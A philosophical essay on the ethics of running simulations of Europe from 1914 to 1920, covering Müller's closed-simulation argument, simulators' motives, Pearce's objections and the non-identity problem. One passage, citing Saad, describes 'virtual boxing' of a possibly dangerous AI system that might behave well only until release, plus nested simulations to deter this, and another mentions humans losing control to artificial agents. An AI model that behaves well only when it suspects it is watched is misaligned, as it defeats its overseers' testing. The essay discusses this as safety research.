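(The law leaves out some technicalities, such as the choice of universal computer.) Observers should therefore expect whatever continues the simplest pattern in their experience so far. Müller proves that such an observer's experiences can end up looking as if they came from an external world with simple laws.

Suppose a simulation exactly replays a conscript's life, including a quiet hour (state x) and his agony after a shell bursts (state y). In the replay, the simulated conscript is certain to go from x to y. Müller, whose own example is a simulated guinea pig, argues that what matters to the one simulated is P(y | x), the probability that someone in state x will go on to experience y, which may differ from what happens in the replay. He considers the simulation acceptable if P(y | x) is close to zero despite what the computer shows, or if it is high but would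 have been just as high without the simulation.

Müller claims that one of two conditions always holds in a closed simulation, which takes in nothing from outside except its starting program and perhaps some random bits. While the simulated creature is still very simple, its likely future may differ from what the computer shows, so no observer should expect the simulated pain. Later the two converge and the observer should expect the pain, but this is because a short program generates that history, which is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone runs the program. Müller compares running it to watching a documentary about a war, which does nothing to the soldiers in the film. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), he adds that shutting down an isolated simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected, because it is more like a movie than a zoo.

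The argument does not cover open simulations, in which information flows in from outside. If the simulators regularly intervene, or talk to the people inside, the simplest explanation of those people's experience eventually includes the simulators' own world. The simulators' choices then affect what happens to them, and Müller regards torturing them as a real "mind crime". He thinks a small amount of intervention may be harmless. A historian who only watches Verdun would not be committing a mind crime, while one who keeps editing soldiers' memories by hand probably would be.

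Intervening in a simulation may not change what the original person experiences. In Müller's example, someone puts a giant pink rabbit wearing a spacesuit next to the house of a simulated woman named Charlie. On his view, Charlie's future depends only on her current state, so she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. The astonished woman in the simulation is now a different observer, whom he calls a changeling and considers no less conscious. By this reasoning, a simulator who made a shell fragment vanish in mid-air would see a conscript saved, but the original conscript would probably still feel the fragment hit him.

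### How far the argument reaches

Müller's argument makes several large assumptions. It assumes that an observer is a pattern with no location in any world, and that the law above governs what observers experience. It also assumes that mathematical existence is enough to make the suffering in an unrun program as real as ours, and that the simulated world has a short program. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate the first premise, which they state as "You are an unembedded pattern." Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes that reality is fundamentally an external physical world, disputes that Müller's theory is coherent. Müller's theorems also hold only for a simplified model in which observers never forget anything.

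The documentary comparison is more convincing for replays than for variations. The soldiers in a documentary suffered in an actual war before anyone watched the film, and a replayed conscript likewise suffered before the replay. The war in a variation existed only as a mathematical possibility before the simulation, so the comparison works only for someone who already accepts that this is enough for the suffering to have been real.

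The requirement of a short program causes a similar difference. A world that develops from a few simple rules has a short program, but a simulation that opens in January 1914 has to begin with the memories of 450 million people. However, Leuenberger (2017) points out in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* that the shortest description of someone who actually lived consists of the laws of physics plus directions for finding that person in the resulting history. The shortest description of invented people may have to locate them through the simulator's world, where someone invented them. The simulation would then resemble an open one, and its people would lose the protection of Müller's argument.

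In *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Krzysztof Sienicki cautions that the theory supplies no ethics, because a law about which states follow which does not assign anyone welfare, rights or moral status. He warns against inferring that ending a simulation is harmless because the people in it may continue from their own point of view, or that identical states always have the same moral status. Müller's conclusion that a closed simulation is ethically unproblematic therefore needs further premises about consciousness and welfare.

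Algorithmic probability does not by itself make the number of simulated people irrelevant either. In Leuenberger's formula for the chance that we are simulated, each group's weight is the number of its mind-states multiplied by a factor for the hardware that runs them. A thousand different simulated populations would weigh about a thousand times as much as one on the same hardware. He also argues that if engineers could make the factor small enough, we could exploit the minds on that hardware freely, though he would give such minds appropriate rights until someone has calculated the factor. On present evidence, the closed-simulation argument is too speculative for a simulator to rely on.

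### A thousand replays and a thousand variations

The people in a variation never lived before, so their suffering doesn't repeat any earlier pain. Duplication and Unification therefore both count it as new. The table shows how many days of dying a simulator adds to the original day in 1916, if each run contains one conscript's last day and the variations all differ.

| View | 1,000 replays | 1,000 variations |
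|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unification | 0 | 1,000 |
| Closed-simulation argument | 0 | 0, if all its premises hold |

The Unification row assumes a finite universe. In an infinite one, Unification implies that the variations would add nothing, but also that an ordinary murder would add nothing, so a simulator who wants to keep the rest of morality can't rely on it. For the whole of Europe, 1,000 variations would put 450 billion people through the war on either view. A thousand exact replays would do the same under Duplication but would add nobody under Unification.

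Some simulations would be part replay and part variation. Suppose 1,000 runs follow actual history from January 1914 until July 1916, then diverge from it and from one another. Under Duplication, someone who lives through all seven years has 7,000 new years of experience. Under Unification, the first two and a half years of each run add nothing new, which leaves about 4,500. The exact figure would be a little lower, because a farmer far from the front might notice no difference for weeks.

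Exact replays may also be rare. Leuenberger argues that if physics is deterministic, most simulated mind-states would have no exact match in history, because ancestor simulations would simplify the physical world. An approximation might still produce the same experience if tiny physical differences do not affect what people feel. But over four years of simulated war, small errors would change who stood where when a shell landed, so an intended replay would become a variation.

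Leonard Dung, writing about AI systems, argues that we should treat even slightly different states of suffering as distinct, whatever we think about the identity of the sufferer. One language model can power billions of agents that want conflicting things, and it would be strange to say that they share only one experience or desire. By that standard, a simulated conscript whose agony differs slightly from the original's adds new suffering.

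A simulator who is unsure which of the two theses is true can weigh them by probability. A simulator who gives Duplication only a 10% chance should still expect 1,000 exact replays to add 100 days of dying. With 1,000 variations, the simulator should expect 1,000 added days, however confident they are in Unification.

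## Why a future civilization might re-create wars, disease and cruelty

A simulator would need a reason to run the war years, whether as replays or as variations. Bostrom's second alternative, that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations, is false if even a few people in a few civilizations have a reason and act on it. Some of the reasons writers have proposed suit a simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920 much better than others, and few of these reasons require re-creating all the suffering of those years.

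### Uses for a simulated past

In *Historical Simulations* (2006), Peter Jenkins argues that a future society will very likely have the ability and motivation to create many completely realistic historical simulations, and that it will overcome any ethical or legal obstacles. In *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), a message to a mailing list for humanities scholars, he names four uses he expects around the middle of this century: historical research, "reflective nostalgia", testing new forms of artificial intelligence, and backing up civilization in dangerous times.

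Historical research is the most obvious reason to simulate 1914. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, an essay about the *Matrix* films, Bostrom (2005) imagines historians who want to learn more about their past or how it might have gone differently. Perhaps Napoleon really conquered Europe, and our world is a simulation of what would have followed if he had lost. A historian might likewise ask whether the First World War would have begun if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo. She could not find the answer in an archive, but she might find it by simulating many variations of events. An exact replay would help her less, because she would first have to recover the state of every brain in Europe in January 1914, and anyone who could do that could presumably learn most of what she wanted to know along the way.

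Nostalgia is an unlikely motive for re-creating a war. Some people might long for the Vienna of 1913, but hardly anybody would long for Verdun, so a nostalgic simulator would reach the war only by letting a pleasant simulation run on. Entertainment is a more likely motive. Bostrom suggests that artists might make simulated worlds as we make films and operas, and that tourists might take holidays in a past era and mix with its inhabitants. Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, describes commercial uses. A company might build a simulated universe for teaching, as a museum exhibit, or to produce training data for machine learning. It might keep the simulation for its own use, sell subscriptions, or let other firms build on it. If it sold tours of the trenches, it would keep them running for as long as customers paid.

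Katsamakas thinks any such simulation must have a business justification, because even an advanced civilization will want to use its resources productively. This is doubtful for a simulation of a few years of history, which the owner of a planetary computer could run on a whim.

Developers of artificial intelligence might also use simulated worlds to test whether a system is safe. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) describes "virtual boxing", in which developers confine a possibly dangerous system to a simulated environment and watch what it does before deciding whether to release it. A clever system might realize it was in a simulation and behave well only until its release. As a partial remedy, Saad suggests putting one simulation inside another and rewarding or punishing the system after an unpredictable delay, so that a system that seems to have got out can't be sure that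 it has. Developers might choose wartime Europe for such a test to see how the system acts when governments are collapsing and everyone is frightened. The simulated Europeans would have to be convincing, even though the developers would be studying only the AI system.

The wish for a backup is a much weaker reason to simulate the past. A civilization that feared for its survival would copy its present, and could store the copy without running it. If experience depends on a computer carrying out the right processes, as Bostrom assumes, a stored copy would feel nothing. Saad discusses refuges in which simulated people would live through a catastrophe and help to rebuild afterwards. Those people would need to understand the civilization's current technology, so simulated farmers and conscripts from 1914 would be of little use.

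Saad's leading example of a research use is forecasting. He suggests that researchers might estimate how likely nuclear war is by simulating many variations of the twenty-first century and counting how many contain one. They could also measure how often climate disasters lead to wars or pandemics, test ways of preventing them, and look for technologies that destroy any civilization that invents them. A historian could similarly simulate the summer of 1914 many times and count how often the assassination of Franz Ferdinand leads to a general war.

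This method needs a lot of runs when the event is rare. If a proportion p of all variations contain a nuclear war, and researchers run n of them, the standard error of their estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose that p is 1% and they want a standard error of a tenth of that. Then

n = (1 − p) / (0.01 × p) = 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900

and about 99 of the 9,900 runs would contain a nuclear war. Saad mentions a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that a large-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. If the simulated wars were as deadly as that, a single estimate would involve about 500 billion deaths. Every run would be a variation, so even Unification would count the suffering in all of them as new. Forecasting is probably the most respectable motive for simulating disasters, and it could also cause the most suffering.

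Some simulators might set out to cause suffering. Saad calls a simulation catastrophic if it threatens millions of people with significant harm, or something comparably bad, and he counts harm to digital minds. Such simulations might arise by accident or from research and entertainment, but also from malice or a wish to threaten or manipulate others. Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated people to study their reactions. Bostrom remarks that one would think only a sadist could want a world with as much pain in it as ours, but he points out that many people lack the scruples that would stop others from creating one. The historians, artists and tourists he imagines doing so would not have to be sadists.

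### How likely Saad thinks these simulations are

Saad's rough estimate is that people are more than 90% likely to run at least thousands of large-scale social simulations within the next century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress. Such simulations model at least tens of thousands of minds, some of each mind's thinking, and their interactions. Most of these simulations need not contain anyone conscious. Developers could make a crude one by scaling up existing strategy games, and by 2023 researchers had placed 25 agents driven by ChatGPT in a simulated social setting.

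He is less sure about simulations that contain conscious minds. He gives about a 60% chance that large-scale ones become feasible, again provided that progress does not halt in the next century. If that happens, he gives about a 60% chance that people knowingly run thousands of them, about a 40% chance that people run thousands without believing that anyone in them is conscious, and about a 25% chance that nobody runs them on that scale. The last figure includes about 5% for a universal ban and about 15% for humans losing control to artificial agents that choose not to run them.

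The three conditional figures add up to 125% because people might run some simulations knowingly and others unknowingly, or disagree about whether a particular simulation contains anyone conscious. The overlap must therefore be 25%.

| Outcome | If conscious simulations are feasible | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands run, only knowingly | 35% | 21% |
| Thousands run, only unknowingly | 15% | 9% |
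| Thousands run, both ways | 25% | 15% |
| Not run on that scale | 25% | 15% |
| Not feasible | n/a | 40% |

Saad's figures imply about a 45% chance that people will run thousands of large simulations containing conscious minds. The chance that they will re-create historical suffering must be lower, because his figures cover every sort of conscious simulation. One example is a future in which copies of human brains do most office work and live in virtual environments, which are cheaper than robot bodies. He also thinks simulations are less likely the more computation they need, and a synapse-level model of 450 million Europeans would need a great deal by the standards of the next century.

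The 40% figure for unknowing simulations matters because a simulator who doesn't believe that anyone will suffer needs no motive for causing suffering. For example, a company that sells simulated trench tours might give its soldiers better memories after customers complain that the soldiers forget them between visits. It might later add friendships, and moods that carry over from one day to the next, without anyone ever deciding to create a person. Saad also expects researchers to find it hard to give up simulations that advance their careers when the danger in any one run is tiny, even if the danger over many runs is large.

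### Whether posthumans would still want to

Bostrom warns against assuming that posthumans would share our desires. They might have full control over their own mental states and get their pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, which is more efficient than building a world for entertainment. Their science might be so advanced that they could learn little more from their past. They might also develop ethical norms against creating such worlds. He offers these only as possible reasons why most advanced civilizations might have no interest in ancestor simulations.

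The suggestion that they would have little to learn is the weakest of these. Saad points out that even superintelligent systems will have limited computing power, so they would have to approximate a society's future rather than work it out exactly from the laws of physics. Simulations are often good for that. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, argues that simulators with complete knowledge and control of a simulation would learn nothing from it, because they would already have built all the information into it. But a programmer can know every line of a chess program and still not know which move it will choose until the computer works it out. Simulators who already knew the outcome would learn nothing, but most would run the simulation because they did not know it.

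David Pearce objects that the plan to run ancestor simulations seems plausible only because of its name. In his reply to the simulation argument on HedWeb, he asks whether our descendants are likely to re-create Auschwitz, slavery, child abuse or the burning of witches. A faithful ancestor simulation would include all of these, so choosing to run one means choosing to re-create them. He adds that if a sociopath today announced a terrorist attack as "running an ancestor simulation", the authorities would lock him up rather than give him a research grant. Because simulations need so little computing power, the simulators might repeat the worst acts in history any number of times.

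The rephrasing works better against some simulations than others. Any long stretch of history contains many ordinary days as well as atrocities, and a description that mentions only the atrocities leaves out most of what the simulator is creating. Describing having a child as creating a person who will fall ill and die has the same flaw. But a simulator who chooses 1914 to 1920 has picked the years of the war and the pandemic, so Pearce's kind of description fits that simulation fairly well. Someone proposing to run it should be able to say "I am going to gas the men at Ypres again" and still want to go ahead. Many people who like the idea of simulating the First World War would hesitate at that sentence, which suggests that they had not thought about the people in it, though a historian who had thought about them might still go ahead.

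Pearce therefore has to explain why posthumans would be kinder than such a historian. He expects our descendants to become better at understanding what it is like to be someone else as they redesign their own minds. He counts this ability as part of intelligence, although ordinary tests do not measure it, and considers its absence an intellectual failing as well as a moral one. In his view, anyone with an inkling of what it is like to burn alive as a witch, or to spend a whole life in a veal crate, would not set out to create such states. He admits that predictions of moral progress can sound naive beside predictions about computing power.

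Gualeni makes a similar assumption, which he calls the "posthuman morality hypothesis." He supposes that a technologically advanced civilization is also likely to be morally advanced, and would consider it a basic duty to protect any being with interests of its own, whatever it is made of. His evidence is the growing academic concern about how we treat artificial beings. He leaves aside evil or deranged simulators because he finds them philosophically uninteresting. That is reasonable for his purposes, but his paper gives no reason to think such simulators would be rare.

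Characters in Iain M. Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), a science fiction novel set among civilizations far more advanced than ours, have the same idea. Nexon (2012), in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, quotes the "Argument of Increasing Decency", according to which "cruelty was linked to stupidity". Anyone clever enough to build a simulation that fooled the novel's superintelligent machines would therefore almost have to be decent. But Banks immediately adds that if those machines live in a simulation, the apparent link between intelligence and decency may be part of the deception.

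Pearce's prediction is also open to doubt in an unsimulated world. Saad mentions the orthogonality thesis, a claim from the literature on artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal. Fritz Haber, for example, was one of the ablest chemists alive when he personally supervised the release of chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Pearce could answer that Haber had the wrong kind of intelligence, and that he expects minds with greater empathy to behave differently for that reason. But Pearce's prediction then depends on posthumans choosing to increase their empathy along with their other abilities. Some might prefer not to, especially if it made their work harder.

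The simulators might not be posthuman in Pearce's sense either. Jenkins expects historical simulations around the middle of this century, and Saad thinks simulated brains could arrive decades before superintelligence. The first people able to simulate the war might have about the same moral abilities as we do. Pearce says that even we would find it abhorrent to bring back the nastier cruelties of the past. Most of us probably would, but we also commit cruelties of our own, such as keeping calves in veal crates.

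Pearce considers the objection that most people value their lives despite the pain in them. A posthuman simulator who agreed might replay as many lives as possible and accept the bad parts. Pearce answers that unless computing power is infinite, every simulation takes the place of another that could have been run. A simulator who wanted to create good lives would therefore do better to run the best lives it could design than lives like ours. He suspects that our attachment to life as it is comes partly from a bias towards whatever already exists. Nobody would choose to repeat their last toothache, and although we care for people with genetic diseases, we do not try to create more people who have them.

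The argument that a computer would be better used to simulate a paradise is a good answer to a simulator who wants to create happy people. It has little force against a historian, a forecaster or a tour company, because a paradise cannot show how a war might have been avoided and would not satisfy a customer who has paid to see the Somme. Even if a paradise is a better use of the computer, its owner might not choose it, particularly when simulating the war would take so little time.

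The other reply is that we know nothing about posthuman motives, which may be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to beetles. We therefore can't rule out that posthumans would run ancestor simulations for reasons we couldn't understand. Pearce concedes that this may be true, but says that we would then have no basis for giving the idea any significant probability. Ancestor simulation appeals to some humans of the early twenty-first century, but it is only one of the immense range of things that posthumans might do.

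A long list of options does not make any particular option unlikely, because a civilization with planet-sized computers can do an enormous number of things at once. Pearce's argument also requires interest in re-creating the war to be extremely improbable, because by Bostrom's formula a very few interested civilizations could be enough to make most people simulated. Ignorance of posthuman motives can't justify that much confidence that no one would be interested. The argument gives good reason to expect most posthumans to refuse to re-create the war, but much less reason to expect all of them to refuse.

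### Whether an accurate simulation must contain pain

Even if simulators wanted to study or watch their ancestors, Pearce also asks why they would create beings that suffer, when they could simulate their ancestors' behaviour formally, as we simulate the weather. Banks gives an answer in a passage of *The Hydrogen Sonata*, reproduced in the forum post *Relevant excerpt from Ian Banks new Culture novel, The Hydrogen Sonata*.

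The civilizations in the novel simulate the consequences of every major decision before they take it. Most of the time, they need only equations that predict how a ruling clique or a whole population will react. When these do not give useful answers, the simulators have to model each person in enough detail to have a personality. This leads to what Banks calls the Simming Problem. He suggests that a simulated person can react just as a real one would only if it also hopes, suffers, loves and dreams. Most people in the novel accept that such a copy has the same rights as the original. Nexon compares these simulations with the agent-based models that social scientists already use, in which many simple simulated individuals interact. As the individuals become more accurate, it gets harder to say why they matter less than we do.

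Banks's reasoning assumes that anything that reacts like a suffering person in every circumstance must be suffering. Functionalists have a reason to agree, since they hold that a state that plays the whole role of pain in a simulated soldier is pain. But if Pearce is right that ordinary computers probably feel nothing, a simulator could re-create a war on one with complete accuracy and no suffering. Pearce's argument about motive would then be no objection to running the simulation. He avoids this difficulty by setting aside his doubts about simulated consciousness before he discusses motive.

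A simulator who takes the functionalist view can still avoid causing a good deal of pain by simulating only what its purpose requires. For example, equations for infection, recovery and death in each district, together with railway timetables and troop movements, should give a reasonable estimate of how many people would have died of influenza in 1918 if the armies had stayed where they were. Simulating each patient's fever would improve the estimate only slightly. The study of nuclear war that Saad mentions also estimated five billion deaths without making anyone live through the famine.

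Questions about what people decided are harder. In the spring of 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in many French divisions refused to attack again. A simulator could represent morale as a number that falls with casualties and rises with leave and hot food, and adjust the formula until the simulated mutinies matched the recorded ones. But to find out whether an earlier offer of leave would have prevented the mutinies, it would have to apply the formula to a case for which it has no records. The answer would depend on things the formula leaves out, such as what the men said to one another about the last attack. A program trained on soldiers' letters and diaries might do better without modelling anyone's brain, though it too would be less reliable in situations that no letter describes. A simulator that keeps finding such errors has a reason to make its soldiers more detailed, and each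 addition brings them closer to the people Banks describes.

A simulator might also need to re-create the distress of individuals when it affected events. Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the German armies in August 1914, broke down under the strain during the Battle of the Marne and lost his command. A simulation of the high command that left out his distress would get September 1914 wrong. The simulator could script his breakdown for a certain day, but then could not find out whether he would have held up if the first weeks had gone better. That would take a model of how strain builds up in Moltke in particular, which is hard to distinguish from a model of Moltke suffering. It would not require putting a million simulated men through the battle, because news of it reached him mostly as reports and figures.

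Entertainment needs much less accuracy. Exhibition visitors who only watch a trench through glass don't need anyone in it to feel anything. A tourist who spends an afternoon in a dugout needs companions who can talk about the food and the shelling for a few hours, and imitations without brain models could probably do that. If she wants to know what a bombardment feels like, she can experience it herself, since she has agreed to go. The ethical problem arises if she returns every month for years and expects a friend, because a character in a long, close relationship is the kind most likely to feel something.

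Gualeni suggests that simulators with complete control could get the information they wanted and then go back and change the simulation so that no one had ever suffered in it. This would not work if the first run contained conscious people, because they would already have suffered while the computer was producing the information. Rewinding the simulation would give them, or people like them, a second, happier history, but it would not undo the first. Editing memories would only make the survivors forget.

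Removing the pain before it occurs would spare people, but it changes the history. If shrapnel hits a conscript in no man's land and the simulator switches off his pain, he lies there quietly. His friends don't hear him screaming, so they don't crawl out to fetch him, and the sniper who would have shot two of them doesn't fire. Both survive, and the rest of the simulation departs from the real history. To avoid this, the simulator could replace the wounded man at the moment of injury with a simple program that screams until the time he would have died. His friends would be too far away to notice, and the history would go on as before. This might remove much of the worst physical agony in the war with very little loss of accuracy, at least for people who die quickly and at a distance from others. It would not help a man who spends weeks in hospital with a nurse who talks to him every day.

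Fear, hunger and grief are harder to remove because almost everyone felt them for years, and they affected almost everything people did. Soldiers without fear would not have dug in as they did, and mothers who did not grieve would have written different letters to the front. A simulator that removed these feelings would produce a peaceful, implausible Europe, which might satisfy a nostalgic customer but would be useless to a historian. So the ordinary distress of hundreds of millions of people is probably more essential to a faithful simulation than the violent deaths for which we remember the war.

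Banks's characters also have to decide what to do with a simulation that has served its purpose. On the view that simulated people have rights, switching them off amounts to genocide. Some civilizations in the novel do it anyway, and others hold that an instant and unexpected end harms nobody. Most either avoid creating such people or run only simulations they are prepared to continue indefinitely. A simulator who adopted the last policy could not stop its simulation of Europe at 1920, and if it let events follow their actual course, the simulation would go on to include the Second World War.

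## The case that creating simulated people who suffer is wrong

Whether the simulator is a historian, a forecaster or a tour company, the main moral objection to running the war years is the same. It has four premises:

1. The simulation contains conscious people.
2. Many of them suffer gravely.
3. Anyone who knowingly creates people who suffer gravely, when able to refrain or to create happier people instead, does wrong.
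4. The simulator has no sufficient excuse.

It follows that the simulator does wrong. The first premise is reasonable for a simulation at the level of synapses, and if it is true, the simulated people matter as much as we do, as Chalmers argues. The second is hard to deny for any faithful simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920. The fourth depends on the particular excuse, such as the value of what a historian might learn. The third is a general claim about creating people, and philosophers debated similar claims long before anyone applied them to computers.

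Taken literally, the third premise is too strong. Parents can always refrain from having children, and almost every life includes some grave suffering, such as a bereavement or a last illness, so the premise would imply that nearly all parents act wrongly. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines creating a woman called Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. He finds it deeply implausible that this would be wrong, though he mentions that a few philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it is. Most people would agree with Pummer. So creating a person who will suffer is not wrong just because someone could have refrained.

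Bostrom makes a similar point about a whole species when he considers whether advanced civilizations might all reject ancestor simulations because of the suffering in them. He argues that, at least to us, it is far from obvious that creating a human race would be wrong, since we tend to think humanity's existence has great ethical value.

We can be glad that something exists without approving of how someone brought it about. A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive and still condemn the people who drove them there. So although hardly anyone thinks, even considering the First World War, that it would have been better if humans had never evolved, it doesn't follow that re-creating the war in a simulation would be acceptable. A simulation of seven bad years would also leave out much of what we value in humanity, including nearly everything people achieved before 1914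 and after 1920. And the simulator's civilization already exists, so humanity doesn't need the simulation in order to have existed.

### Whom the simulator wrongs

A harder objection is that the simulator wrongs nobody. Suppose a simulated baker from Lyon spends four years in the trenches, loses an arm, and still has a life worth living. Without the simulation, he would never have existed, so it is hard to see how the simulator has made him worse off.

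Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, starts from the fact that if your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else instead of you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains how this fact conflicts with the person-affecting intuition, which in Parfit's words is that "what is bad must be bad for someone". In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple signs a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. The contract therefore seems bad for nobody, yet signing it is outrageous.

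Some philosophers accept that the couple does nothing wrong. David Boonin suggests that the example misleads us because a low quality of life usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that this case is an exception. But philosophers who have known the argument for decades and keep the exception in mind still find such choices wrong.

Others argue that an act can harm a person without making them worse off. Seana Shiffrin gives the example of someone who drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. The blow harms you, even if the gold more than makes up for it. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that causing a person pain, injury or death harms them, whatever benefits come with it. On that view, the simulator harms the baker when the shell takes off his arm.

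People usually reply by comparing such harms to surgery. A surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to repair the heart causes a serious wound but does no wrong, because the patient will die without the operation. Parfit suggested that rights might work in the same way. If we can respect a person's right only by preventing them from existing, and they are glad to exist, we can perhaps treat the right as waived.

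This comparison does not help the simulator, because the patient needs the incision to live but the baker does not need the war to exist. Kavka's couple could not realistically have had the same child without the contract, because they could not control which sperm reached the egg. A simulator can control who is created. The baker begins as a description of a brain and body in January 1914, and the simulator could load the same description into a Europe where the archduke's driver takes the correct turn. The same man would then keep both arms and go on baking in Lyon. By simulating the war, the simulator makes him much worse off than he could have been.

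Even a strict defender of the person-affecting intuition can accept this complaint. Pummer defends a version in which the reasons for and against an act depend entirely on what particular individuals could say about it from their own points of view. He thinks nobody has to create Amy, however happy she would be, because if she never exists she has no point of view from which to object. But he thinks it would be wrong to create her with 40 years of happiness if she could have had 60, because she could then object to getting less.

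Melinda Roberts has argued that even Kavka's couple made their child worse off. The laws of physics allowed them to refuse the contract and conceive at exactly the same moment, and before they decided, the chance of having that particular child was tiny either way. Other philosophers dispute her reasoning about the probabilities, but a simulator who can copy the same person into a better world doesn't have to rely on chance.

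Someone could fairly ask whether the baker would be the same person without the war. Hause, in *Is it wrong to create an AI agent*, asks whether a programmer who gives an AI a "sad" disposition instead of a "happy" one has made one individual worse off or created a different individual. That question is hard because the programmer alters the agent itself. But a simulator who calls off the war alters only the baker's surroundings, and few people think the men who fought in 1914 would have been different people if they had stayed home.

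The reply works less well for people who exist only because of the war. A girl conceived during her father's leave in 1917 would not have existed in a peaceful Europe. In a replay, the simulator knows about her beforehand and could give her a place in a better world. In a variation, the simulator cannot plan a better life for her in advance, because nobody knows what she will be like until the simulation reaches her conception. From then on, though, it could end the war around her, and if it does not, she has the same complaint as the baker.

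### Happier worlds on the same computer

Pearce's point on HedWeb that the same computers could run paradises casts doubt on the simulators' motives, and it also supplies the alternative that the third premise mentions. A pleasant world of the same size would need roughly as much computing power as the war, because almost all of that power goes to simulating brains. In the European case, that means simulating up to about three billion years of human experience. If a planetary computer can run the war using almost none of its capacity, it could also have made everyone in the simulation happy without using much more.

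The argument seems to prove too much. A computer that forecasts the weather could be simulating happy people instead, and it seems absurd to blame the forecasters for that. Total utilitarianism, the view that we should always produce the greatest total welfare, can't avoid this implication, because it counts every happy life we fail to create as a loss. Pummer points out that it could oblige everyone now alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10^40 happy people rather than 10^20.

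But you can object to simulating the war without believing that anyone has a duty to create happy people. Pummer gives an example in which you can create nobody, create Amy with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. He thinks it is permissible to create nobody and wrong to create Amy. Her suffering is a reason against creating her. Her happiness would justify creating her if the only alternative were creating no one, but it can't justify choosing her over Bobby, who would be just as happy. A simulator can therefore use the computer for weather forecasts, or switch it off, without wronging anyone, but a simulator who creates people has to consider how much less they might have suffered.

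On this view, the simulator does not have to create the best possible world, either. If neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer at all, Pummer thinks it would be permissible to create Amy with 40 happy years instead of Bobby with 60, though he admits that many people feel otherwise. By the same reasoning, a simulator does nothing wrong by running a modestly pleasant Europe of 1913 instead of a paradise, and the objection to running the Europe of 1916 is that people in it suffer, not that a better world was possible.

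With unlimited computing power, the simulator could run both the paradise and the war, so the war would not replace anything. The baker could still say that he belonged in the paradise.

### A hundred lives

The disagreement between moral theories is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a simulator can run a war world with 100 people in it. Each has a welfare level for life as a whole, where zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Ninety of them have lives at +10, and ten have lives at −50. The total is

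90 × 10 + 10 × (−50) = 900 − 500 = +400

The simulator could also run a peaceful world, where 100 people each have a life at +50, for a total of +5,000, or run nothing, for a total of zero.

Total utilitarians rank the peaceful world first, the war world second and creating nothing last. They would say that running the war world is wrong only because the peaceful one is available. If it were not, they would think the simulator obliged to run the war world repeatedly, with different people each time. A million runs would create ten million miserable lives and a total welfare of +400 million.

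Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. A simple version multiplies every negative number by a weight w, so the war world is worth 900 − 500w, which is below zero when w is more than 1.8. Someone who counts suffering double would put the war world at −100 and prefer to run nothing. On the strictest version, happiness can't make up for suffering at all, so the ninety good lives don't offset the ten bad ones.

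These figures probably make the war world look better than it would be, because a person with a net score of +10 can still suffer a great deal. Suppose that each of the ninety has 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and that each of the ten has 10 of happiness and 60 of suffering. The total is still +400, but that is 5,500 units of happiness minus 5,100 of suffering, so any weight on suffering above about 1.08 makes the war world worse than nothing. If each person in the peaceful world has 55 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, that world is better than nothing for any weight below 11. The strictest version would rule out the peaceful world too, since it contains some suffering.

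A view based on individual complaints doesn't involve adding up scores this way. The ten miserable people have a strong complaint against the simulator for creating them. The other ninety have reason to be grateful, and Pummer thinks this can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. He thinks happiness justifies suffering more easily within one life than across different people's lives. Still, he would allow someone to create billions of very happy people along with one slightly miserable person, and suspects that billions of very happy people might justify even one thoroughly miserable life. But he thinks no number of marginally happy people could justify a thoroughly miserable life.

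He sets no exact threshold. The war world has only nine people at +10 for each person at −50, and a life at +10 is poor compared with those in the peaceful world. So running the war world is probably wrong on his view, even when the only alternative is to run nothing. When the peaceful world could be run instead, running the war world is clearly wrong, because on the breakdown above it contains about ten times as much suffering and no more happiness.

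| View | War world or nothing | War world or peaceful world | Peaceful world or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | War world | Peaceful world | Peaceful world |
| Suffering-focused, double weight | Nothing | Peaceful world | Peaceful world |
| Suffering-focused, strictest | Nothing | Peaceful world | Nothing, if it contains any suffering |
| Individual complaints | Probably nothing | Peaceful world | Either |

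The views agree on the middle column, which is the choice that a simulator with full control faces. This suggests a more defensible third premise, that it is wrong to create people who suffer gravely when one could instead give the same people, or others, much happier lives with much less suffering. The revised premise rules out simulating the war unless some excuse applies, but it rarely rules out having children, because ordinary parents seldom have such an option.

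A defender of the war world might argue that it offers positive expected welfare. Someone about to enter it without knowing which life they would get would have a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −50, for an expected welfare of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4. Pummer accepts similar reasoning when a single person has a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of a short miserable life. But the simulator is creating all 100 people, and ten of them are certain to have the miserable lives. In a replay, the simulator knows in advance who those ten are. The gamble is also worse than the peaceful world, which offers everyone +50.

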